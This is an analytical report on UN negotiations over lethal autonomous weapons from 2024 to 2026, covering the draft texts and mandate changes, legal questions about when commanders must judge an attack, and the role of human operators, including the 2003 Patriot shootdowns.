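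Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, combined states' proposals into a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it through 30 days of formal meetings over three years. A November 2024 version prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A year later, the chair had replaced that prohibition with softer wording.

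### The rolling text of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has five parts and sets out wording the group had provisionally agreed on, on the understanding that none of it was final until the whole text was agreed.

Part I describes what UN texts call lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). These combine weapons and other components, and can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set its target parameters beforehand, so the Harpy, a munition that searches for radar signals, would be included.

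Part II restates that IHL governs all weapons, past, present and future, and imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It also restates that IHL applies fully to the "development and use" of LAWS, and repeats the Martens clause, which some supporters of a ban rely on.

Part III contains the prohibitions and control measures. Most of the prohibitions repeat existing rules, such as the bans on attacking civilians and on inherently indiscriminate weapons. One forbids using LAWS if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as IHL requires in the circumstances, which is very close to the ICRC's idea of control over effects. Part III does not forbid weapons that target people, so supporters of a ban had already failed to win their main demand.

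The central sentence of Part III is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS are lawful. It then lists measures that states "should" take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations with "due regard for ethical considerations"
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
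- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects"

The phrase "is needed" supports the ICRC's claim that IHL already requires human control, while "should" allows a government to treat each measure as good practice that it may adapt or omit.

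Part IV covers steps before deployment and during the rest of a weapon's life. States should review the weapon's legality, test it in realistic simulations, train its operators, and reduce both bias in its data and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under Part V, on accountability, responsibility stays with states and individuals, and states must have ways of investigating possible violations of IHL.

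### What changed in September 2026

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the second day, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form. On the final afternoon, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group's report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is therefore recorded as adopted on 4 September, although delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September.

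| Matter | Rolling text, December 2025 | By the end of the September 2026 session |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law that the weapons' use must respect | International law, in particular IHL | Law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| Design and development | Developers must take the rules into account | References removed |
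| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Present in the September draft, then removed |
| Number of engagements | States should limit it | Missing from the chair's text in the final week |
| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must" conduct them, under their own obligations |

Delegates spent much of the week discussing a change in the order of "judgement" and "control". Israel and Britain supported the new order, which attaches "human" to "judgement" alone, for the reasons set out above. According to the United Nations transcript, Greece accepted it because another part of the draft made clear that people exercise the control. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to qualify both words. The change favours the view that existing law is enough, because a government can now describe a boundary programmed into a munition as "control" without anyone supervising the flight.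 The new order is also compatible with the ICRC's idea of control over effects. The word "context" moved to a separate paragraph about what people should consider when they exercise judgement.

The range of law covered by the text also became narrower. Bangladesh had wanted it to refer to international law in general, so that it would include human rights law, criminal law and the rules on when states may use force, while Israel wanted it to mention only IHL. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text is limited to IHL. The chair described it slightly more broadly, as covering international law applicable in armed conflict, which is close to wording Britain had suggested. On either account, the text does not deal with police use of autonomous weapons.

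At the start of the week, the chair's text no longer mentioned a limit on the number of the weapon's engagements, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to put it back. The ICRC also wanted to restore a rule restricting the weapon to targets that are military by nature. Neither the chair nor Human Rights Watch mentioned either limit when describing the adopted report.

Limits on area and duration remained under discussion, but the draft set no maximum for either. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" made safeguards optional. The ICRC read "can" to mean that a user must always be *able* to impose the limit, even if a particular attack does not call for it. On that reading, a commander could let a Harpy search a wide stretch of sea, but only if the weapon's search area could be restricted. On the reading that Bangladesh feared, the commander could also use a version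 whose search area could not be restricted.

The draft included the words "predictable" and "reliable" by September, but delegates removed them before the December text, along with references to explaining and tracing what a system does. This was a defeat for the sponsors of Draft Protocol VI, whose 2023 revision relied on similar tests. It did less damage to the idea of control over effects because, according to the chair, the final text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. To anticipate those effects, a commander has to know how the weapon behaves, even if the text does not require the weapon to be predictable. The deletion matters more to engineers, who lose a standard for testing the weapon before any commander receives it.

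Some changes weakened the text, but the one on legal reviews strengthened it. In December, the draft listed legal reviews among the things states "should" do, and by the last afternoon it used "must". However, Turkey said, according to the UN transcript, that "must" only reflected obligations a state already had. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, added that accepting the text did not mean acknowledging that its rules were settled customary law. Supporters of human control can therefore cite the report as a statement that no state blocked, but it is weak evidence that states regard every "must" in it as binding.

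### The last hours of drafting

The Washington Post reconstructed the final day from documents and three people familiar with the closed-door talks, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises its report. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, after officials had switched off the UN cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. The two delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", the reference to ethics, and a provision that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, citing the same Post report, said that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

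The American and Russian foreign ministries did not respond to the Post's requests for comment, so this account comes mainly from people who may have disliked the result. Austria partly confirmed it in public the following week. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, it complained that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

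It is less clear how much the deleted provision on reviewing targets would have required. If a person had to approve each target after the machine found it, the weapon would no longer be autonomous in the UN's sense, so the rule would have amounted to a ban on autonomous targeting. The closest wording in the December text called only for a person to assess legal obligations with regard to the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, which a commander could do before launch.

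Xinhua also noted that several of the deleted provisions resemble parts of the Pentagon's 2023 directive, so the United States was removing from an international text some standards it already applied at home. The report was not binding, but its paragraphs were meant to be a basis for a later instrument, which may explain why the two governments disputed them.

### The new characterization

Paragraph 25 of the report contains the first description of lethal autonomous weapon systems that the group adopted as part of a full set of elements. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari calls the description a mixed success because it is detailed but leaves important questions open.

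| December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components | A combination of weapons and components "operating together" |
| "Can identify, select, and engage a target" | "Is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| A separate clause includes non-lethal uses | "In a way that results in loss of life" |
| No intervention by "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |

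On the final afternoon, the chair explained that the group understood the words "is capable of" to apply to everything after them in the paragraph, regardless of a system's intended purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them. The Phalanx gun is therefore covered even though it was designed to shoot down missiles. The Super aEgis II sentry gun also seems to be covered when its owner has set it to wait for a human command, because it is still capable of firing without one.

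This broad scope favours those who want strict rules. It is closer to the American and ICRC definitions than to the British one of 2017. But a government gives up little by agreeing that its Phalanx is a LAWS if it already accepts the duties attached to that label. The paragraph also allows for later changes, since it is "without prejudice to future understandings", as Turkey recalled.

Under the chair's explanation, a weapon capable of killing qualifies as a LAWS however someone uses it, while a jammer that can only disrupt radar signals does not. Without that explanation, the phrase about loss of life could have narrowed the category a great deal. A Harpy, for example, might have counted as a LAWS when it killed a radar crew but not when it hit an empty truck. The paragraph does not indicate how likely a death must be, so it is unclear whether the category includes weapons such as a small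 interceptor drone that rams other drones and might kill someone when the wreckage falls.

Another sentence excludes weapons that attack targets a person has chosen. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people responsible for the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which tanks to hit, it is still a LAWS. The Pentagon's 2023 directive makes nearly the same distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

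Sari's main concern is the phrase "operating together". Under the earlier wording, a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to function. A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so the station would not have been part of it. The chair said the new words meant the same thing and only avoided a term that delegations understood in different ways. Sari doubts this, because engineers build functional integration into a weapon on purpose, while sensors, software and launchers can operate together in loose and changing combinations. In a large network, one sensor might find the target today and another tomorrow, so nobody could list in advance which parts make up the weapon.

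The looser wording closes the "system of systems" loophole that UNIDIR identified in 2017, but leaves it uncertain where the weapon ends and therefore what a legal review has to examine. This is a serious problem for a targeting network spread over satellites, drones and artillery, though it hardly affects a Harpy, whose seeker and warhead are in one airframe.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

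The report recommended that states at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group would continue. At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing, and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for further restrictions and wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". Turkey had already objected to treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

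The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol. Magnus Løvold followed the week in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that supports a treaty. In Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the wording of the mandate changes as follows:

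| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing IHL, adding rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
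| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia had delayed the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. According to Løvold, the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing it to accept any negotiations, and it also objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Before the last round of objections, the majority had dropped the commitment to a binding text to try to win over Russia and the United States. The final changes removed the verb and any indication of what the instrument would contain.

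The resulting mandate gives the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Jurist reported that the group is also to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and that states will decide this only after the drafting.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners saw it as a failure, and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states had put the problem off for another two years. The ICRC regretted the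 lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The mandate's wording gives the Swiss reading some support. The 2023 mandate was to formulate *elements* of an instrument, while the new one is to elaborate the instrument itself. This goes further than the discussion forum Russia had asked for in September. The word "elaborate" also does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty in 2024.

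Unlike that committee, which knew from the start that it was writing a convention, the GGE does not know what kind of text it is writing. This makes drafting harder, because a government may accept a strict rule in a declaration that it would refuse in a treaty. States that want binding rules may spend two years making concessions for a text that never becomes binding. The campaigners are right that this was a substantial loss, but the veto they complain about would also have applied to a protocol negotiated under the stronger mandate.

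### How many states want a treaty?

Reports on the talks give very different numbers of supporters because they count different things.

| Number | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | September 2026 | States that had expressed support for moving to negotiations on a binding instrument |
| 98 | November 2026 | States that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one |
| About 130 | September 2026 | All 128 parties to the CCW, none of which blocked the GGE's report |

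The figure of 76 states is the most useful measure of firm support. It is up from 42 a year earlier, when Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group, counted the states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Of the 76, 70 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. The other six can speak at its meetings but cannot take part in its decisions.

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states halfway through the Review Conference, 22 more than in September. The later count includes states that were only "open to" negotiations, so the increase does not mean that 22 governments had changed their minds. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* describes the September report as an agreement by 128 countries. That figure, which includes Russia and Turkey, does not measure support for a treaty, because consensus means only that nobody objected.

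Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out before the last GGE session that Article 8 of the CCW allows a majority of parties to have a conference convened to negotiate a new protocol. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in a statement are a majority, but they have not shown that they would all request such a conference over the objections of Russia and the United States.

### The General Assembly

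Human Rights Watch (2022) argued that states should negotiate a treaty outside the CCW because its members must reach consensus, have no deadlines and lack a common purpose. The UN General Assembly is the obvious alternative because it decides by vote and no state has a veto.

The Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The second, in December 2024, passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions and created a new forum in New York (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Representatives of 96 countries attended the forum's first meeting in May 2025, which Human Rights Watch (2025) described as the Assembly's first on the subject. But states were voting for discussion, not for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) explains that the 2025 resolution asked the CCW to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations.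 The resolution therefore supported the Geneva talks instead of replacing them. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* apparently refers to the vote in autumn 2026.

The Assembly's resolutions have a wider legal basis than the GGE's report. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that IHL, human rights law and the UN Charter all apply to these weapons. A treaty negotiated in the Assembly could therefore cover policing, and could include the prohibition on targeting people, which was never added to the GGE's rolling text.

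None of the General Assembly's resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 opened treaty negotiations. Løvold concluded after the Review Conference that states serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW. But many of the governments that voted for the resolutions also want to keep Russia, the United States and China in the talks, and moving the talks to the Assembly would risk losing those three. The Assembly launched the negotiations that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

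## Can a commander judge an attack before the target is known?

The elements the GGE adopted in September 2026 do not set how long before a strike a person may make the judgements that IHL requires. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may have to judge an attack hours ahead, without knowing which object the weapon will hit. Israel considers that measures taken before use can be enough. According to the United Nations transcript, Ecuador told the GGE that a prior human evaluation is not enough on its own.

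In 2021 Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac found that states had yet to set out detailed positions on how close to a strike a commander must assess it. The prevailing view was that the assessment has to be closer to the strike when the surroundings change faster or civilians are more likely to be there. The GGE's chair had noted in 2020 that states wanted human judgement to be "reasonably temporally proximate" to an attack. That could mean minutes before a strike beside a busy road, or many hours before one over an empty sea.

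### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 gives an attacker four main duties, and they depend on timing in different ways.

| Duty | What people can settle before launch | What may need someone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Whether everything that could match the target profile is a military objective | Whether an object still qualifies, if its status depends on how the enemy uses it |
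| Choose means and methods | The weapon, warhead, time and area | Little, unless the weapon can take new instructions |
| Refrain from disproportionate attacks | The harm and the advantage to expect across the whole area and flight | Changes that nobody could foresee |
| Cancel or suspend | Rules for breaking off that people program into the weapon | Anything its sensors cannot detect |

A commander can verify targets in advance if everything that matches the profile will still be a military objective when the weapon finds it. An enemy warship meets this condition. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts it with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Objects that the enemy only intends to use are even harder to verify, because identifying them requires judging the enemy's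 intentions. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, some states presume that anything inside a defined area of heavy fighting, sometimes called a "kill box", is a lawful target. This presumption makes verification easy only by assuming what the commander is supposed to verify.

The duty is to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and its wording does not require the attacker to know each one individually. Verifying a whole class of objects can therefore be enough, provided the class contains nothing civilian and its members do not change status while the weapon is in flight.

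A commander has to choose the weapon and tactics before launch in any case. The United States told the GGE in September 2026 that the right measure may be to change the time or place of an attack, not merely to restrict them. Although it resists a treaty, it also objected to draft wording that said users "can" limit a weapon's effects. In its view, people must actually limit those effects as far as the rules on attacks require.

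Proportionality is suited to advance judgement because it compares the civilian harm and military advantage expected from an attack. But this is difficult when the target is unknown, because the commander has to estimate the harm for every place where the weapon might strike. The ICRC's position paper includes indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable, such as the deaths that follow when a strike cuts power to a hospital. The estimate of military advantage also has to remain valid for the whole flight.

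The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is the hardest to meet by judging in advance. It applies when a reason to stop "becomes apparent" during the attack, but once a weapon without a radio link is in the air, no one who learns of such a reason can act on it. Some states and experts conclude from this duty and the general duty of constant care that users must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it. Others reply that attackers need take only the precautions that are practicable at the time. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac point out that this does not settle whether the relevant time is when the weapon is activated or when it reaches the target area.

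The United States separated the two kinds of precaution at the same session. It said that three measures are always necessary:

- a responsible chain of command
- an assessment of the anticipated effects
- measures to limit civilian harm

Ireland and others raised the concern that a long time could pass between a human judgement and the weapon's effects. In response, the American delegation proposed listing measures "to the extent feasible to redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", even though intervening in the weapon's operation or neutralising it is sometimes not feasible.

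The American reading fits the text better than a rule that every weapon must have a radio link. But under the duty governing the choice of weapons, a commander cannot escape the duty to suspend an attack by picking a weapon that nobody can call back.

### One launch, one attack or several?

A Harpy destroys itself along with its target, so one launch leads to at most one strike. But a Phalanx may fire at a dozen missiles after a single activation, and a swarm may hit many vehicles. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation. The United States said in a 2019 working paper, which Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac quote, that firing a weapon once might be only part of an attack, and that merely activating it "might not constitute an 'attack' at all".

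Whether an operation counts as one attack or several can change the result of the proportionality assessment. Suppose a swarm is to destroy five radars. The commander expects no civilian deaths at four of them, which stand in open country, and ten at the fifth, which stands beside a clinic. If the operation is one attack, the commander weighs ten deaths against the destruction of five radars. If it is five attacks, the commander must weigh the same ten deaths against the destruction of one. Some states assess military advantage from an attack "as a whole", which favours treating the operation as one attack. Treating it as five protects the clinic better. It also recognises that identical objects need not be equally valuable, since aircraft may be able to fly round the fifth radar once the other four are gone.

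Article 51 gives the second sum some support. It forbids an attacker to bombard several clearly separate military objectives in a town as though they were one, which shows that the drafters saw a danger in pooling targets. But the rule covers only places with a concentration of civilians, so it does not settle how to count strikes spread across the countryside.

It can also be unclear when an attack begins and ends. A munition that starts searching only when it reaches its area puts nobody in direct danger on the way there, so the attack might begin on arrival. This would reduce how far ahead the commander must predict only if someone could still act on changes during the journey. The attack might end when the weapon runs out of ammunition, stops searching or shuts down. Sending the weapon a new target profile in flight may start a new attack, with a new duty to assess it, but pausing and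 resuming may not.

### A worked example: hunting radars

This example is invented, and its numbers describe no real weapon. A munition hunts mobile military radars. Whenever it meets a civilian object that resembles one, such as a van carrying a weather radar, there is a 1 in 100 chance that it takes the object for a target. The errors are independent of each other. If it meets *n* such objects, then:

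chance of at least one false match = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

With five such objects in an area of 10 square kilometres, the chance is about 5 per cent. At the same density, an area of 400 square kilometres contains 200 of them, and the chance rises to about 87 per cent, even though the munition is no less accurate.

Those figures apply if nothing moves. Suppose instead that traffic replaces all the objects every hour and the munition searches for nine hours.

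| Search area | Time searching | Civilian look-alikes met | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | Under an hour | 5 | 5% |
| 10 km² | Nine hours | 45 | 36% |
| 400 km² | Under an hour | 200 | 87% |
| 400 km² | Nine hours | 1,800 | Practically certain |

Limits on area and time reduce the number of civilian objects that the weapon meets, while a limit on the type of target lowers the error rate. If the commander restricts the munition to a signal that civilian equipment hardly ever gives off, the rate might fall to 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one error among 200 civilian objects would then be about 2 per cent, lower than for the small area with the original profile. This is why the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

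A false match does not always lead to a strike on a civilian object, because a munition with one warhead may find the real radar first. If the munition always recognises the real radar and is equally likely to meet it at any point in the search, it would hit a civilian object instead of the radar in about 2.5 per cent of short searches of the small area and 57 per cent of short searches of the large one.

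The 87 per cent figure assumes that errors are independent. If all 200 vans carry the same model of weather radar, the munition may misread every one of them or none. The chance of any error is then lower, but an error would recur with every van the munition encountered. The error rate also depends on the conditions of use. The ICRC says in its position paper that users have to understand how darkness, weather and enemy deception affect the sensors, so a rate from daytime trials may be wrong at night.

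IHL sets no numerical threshold, so neither 5 nor 87 per cent is lawful or unlawful in itself. The ICRC writes that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law. Read literally, that would rule out a 5 per cent risk, and probably most other weapons too. Elsewhere the same paper requires only that the user be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate, which soldiers can meet. In its example, activating a weapon that targets a type of troop carrier would be indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. The commander should clearly expect this at 87 per cent, but at 5 per cent it is open to argument, and a lawyer would ask what a "reasonable military commander" would have done. Ukraine reminded the GGE that this standard comes from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

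The duty to take feasible precautions can settle some cases without any threshold. If intelligence places the radar in one valley, a commander who lets the munition search 400 square kilometres instead of 10 adds a large risk for no benefit. This breaches the duty even if the munition hits nothing civilian.

A smaller search area reduces the total risk only if it reflects knowledge of where the target is, or if someone checks each area before the launch. Suppose nobody knows where the radar is, and the commander divides the 400 square kilometres into 40 squares and sends a munition to each. Each launch would carry only a 5 per cent risk of a false match, but the chance of at least one across all 40 would still be 87 per cent. Counting every engagement separately protected the clinic in the earlier case, but here it would make each of the 40 launches look acceptable. Whoever plans the operation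 therefore has to consider the total risk as well as the risk of each strike.

### Three kinds of weapon compared

The same variables explain why some autonomous weapons have caused much less legal trouble than others.

| Variable | Phalanx on a ship | Harpy | Newer loitering munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Fast objects closing on the ship | Radar signals | Radars, vehicles and potentially people |
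| Area | Close around the ship | Set before launch, possibly wide | Varies with the model and the mission |
| Time | Seconds for each engagement, though the gun may stay on for hours | Up to hours | Minutes to hours |
| Civilians nearby | Usually few at sea | Depends on the search area | Often some, near towns and roads |
| Can a person step in? | Yes, if there is time | No | Depends on the radio link and the mode |

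Nearly every variable is favourable for the Phalanx. The crew can judge in advance that an object flying at the ship at a missile's speed is a missile. This judgement holds while the ship is in open water but not when it approaches a busy port, where the crew can set the gun to require approval before firing.

A Harpy's target type makes an attack easier to judge in advance, since military radars are military objectives by nature. But its flight is long and allows little human intervention, so whether a commander can judge the attack at launch depends almost entirely on the area people choose. The judgement could remain sound for the whole flight over a stretch of coast where only the enemy's air defences transmit, but near a civilian airport it might become unsound within an hour.

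Loitering munitions, the wider family that includes the Harpy, are harder to classify. Many newer ones carry a camera and a radio link, so an operator can look at the target and call off the attack. Such a munition becomes autonomous if its software is allowed to choose a different vehicle after the link fails, and a commander who permits this has to judge the attack in advance as if there were no link.

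The ICRC's position paper reports a trend towards using autonomous weapons against more kinds of target and in more situations, and names offensive loitering munitions as an example. Reports that some of these munitions have already attacked people on their own are disputed. The trend worsens every variable in the table. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues conclude that users need to supervise an autonomous weapon in all but "the most static and predictable" environments. A Harpy over an isolated air-defence site may meet that exception, but a munition that searches for trucks along a road used by refugees does not.

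### When an engagement lasts seconds

On 1 September 2026 Singapore used its air-defence example to argue against an Irish proposal that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". In this hypothetical case, threats arrive within seconds, and a person probably could not think fast enough to intervene meaningfully. Singapore also wanted the text to keep the word "anticipated" before "effects", because the law requires attackers to forecast effects but not to predict them perfectly.

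This is right as a claim about those few seconds, and Finland made the point more generally. It said that every weapon has a point of no return after which nobody can abort the attack. A rifle bullet passes that point as soon as it is fired. A rule that required that people be able to intervene at every moment would therefore prohibit far more than autonomous weapons.

One can accept Singapore's air-defence example and still answer it with the ICRC's idea of control over effects, because the crew exercises most of that control before the missile appears. Each engagement lasts seconds, but the system may be active all day, and the crew can change its settings or turn it off throughout.

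Singapore's example shows that intervention is sometimes impossible, but not that a judgement at launch is always enough. The target in that example is an incoming weapon, whose status will not change, and the strike follows the last human check too quickly for much else to change. Neither is true of a long search. A munition that circles for nine hours leaves a person plenty of time to think, so if nobody can intervene, it is because the enemy is jamming the link or the commander chose a munition without one. Jamming can make intervention unfeasible in the legal sense, but a commander must justify choosing a munition without a link.

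### A weapon that changes during the mission

A commander who judges an attack at launch also assumes that the weapon will keep behaving as expected. In the invented example, the error rate of 1 in 100 came from one version of the software. If the munition keeps learning in flight, nobody knows the error rate of the version that reaches the target area, so the commander cannot work out the risk. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues report that critics call such weapons "unpredictable by design".

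The ICRC extends the objection to complex swarms, whose members can together behave in ways that none was individually designed to. Users could predict such a swarm's behaviour only through probability distributions, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could then reasonably anticipate its effects. If this is an objection to probabilities as such, it goes too far, because gunners have long worked with the odds that a shell will land wide. A commander needs a distribution that trials have measured and that will still be valid during the attack. No such distribution is available for a system that rewrites its own rules for choosing targets.

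Other changes are harmless, so the important question is which functions may change. Learning to save fuel in a headwind, for example, does not change what a munition will hit. Limits on area and flight time can also stay fixed while the system learns, if engineers put them where the learning software cannot modify them.

Delegates argued about this in September 2026, because the draft barred a weapon from substantially modifying its own mission parameters unless a human carried out or authorised the change. Israel wanted to forbid only modifications that would violate IHL, since a system could lawfully update itself within limits that people had set beforehand. China feared that the clause might imply constant human control. Belgium worried that it was too weak, because an employee of the manufacturer could approve a change that the weapon proposed, and asked that the human be someone operating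 the system. On the last day, according to the UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the provision did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised, including for navigation and self-protection.

Israel's wording is weak because applying it requires judging whether a particular change would violate IHL, and after launch the machine may have to make that judgement alone. Turkey's reading avoids this problem, because people set the outer limits before launch and can judge everything the system might do within them. It works as long as those limits are narrow. If a commander authorised a munition to attack "any military vehicle", the authorisation would cover so many possible changes that it would give little indication of what the munition would hit.

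A weapon can also change without learning anything. The shifting sensor networks that Aurel Sari describes for EJIL: Talk! are an example. If a drone with a good camera drops out and an older radar replaces it, the error rate changes even though the software stays the same. The commander needs to have assessed the weakest combination the network might use.

### The evidence that would settle the point

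Part of the dispute is about facts that militaries could measure. For example, they could measure how often a weapon mistakes each kind of civilian object for a target, in places similar to those where it will operate and against an enemy who tries to deceive it. If they published these rates along with the density of such objects, a commander could do the radar calculation with measured values.

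Records from weapons that people can still call off would be even more useful. They could show how often operators abort a strike, how long after launch, and whether the commander could have foreseen the reason. If almost all the reasons were foreseeable, relying on a careful judgement at launch would be little worse than supervising the weapon in flight. If operators often aborted after 20 minutes because an unexpected vehicle had arrived, that would be a good argument for keeping unsupervised flights in similar places under 20 minutes. Analysts would have to allow for operators wrongly aborting some strikes and wrongly continuing others. The delegates who debated the wording on the afternoon of 1 September argued from examples and offered no such figures.

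What states accept as law determines whether Article 57 obliges an attacker to keep the ability to intervene where that is feasible, or allows a sound forecast to replace it. Military manuals and legal reviews would be the best evidence if governments published them, because they can record the reason for a restriction. A manual might limit a munition to one hour of searching to save fuel or to avoid hitting friendly forces. If the stated reason is instead that the duty to suspend an attack requires the limit, the manual supports the view that a judgement made at launch expires.

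## Do human operators exercise real control?

Operators who can call off a strike by radio, or who must approve each target before a weapon fires, can prevent a mistake only if they notice that something is wrong. Governments often cite such operators as evidence of human control. Whether these operators actually exercise control depends on how they respond to the machine's output and what other information they have.

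### Too much trust, or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, can lead an operator to act on a wrong recommendation or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

Mistakes by either humans or machines can kill civilians. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement.

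Better software does not remove automation bias and may increase it, because people have little reason to check a system that has consistently been right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more errors from automation bias with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a radar symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically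 and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. They had about one minute to decide and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of them beyond the crew's control. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed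 in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery did too. Each site's report made the other two more confident, and the command centre ordered a launch.

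John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for over 35 years, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before the system fired. When interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile found no target where the track was and homed in on the jet instead. If Hawley is right, the launch was triggered by taking the launchers off standby, a step commanders had added to keep a person in control.

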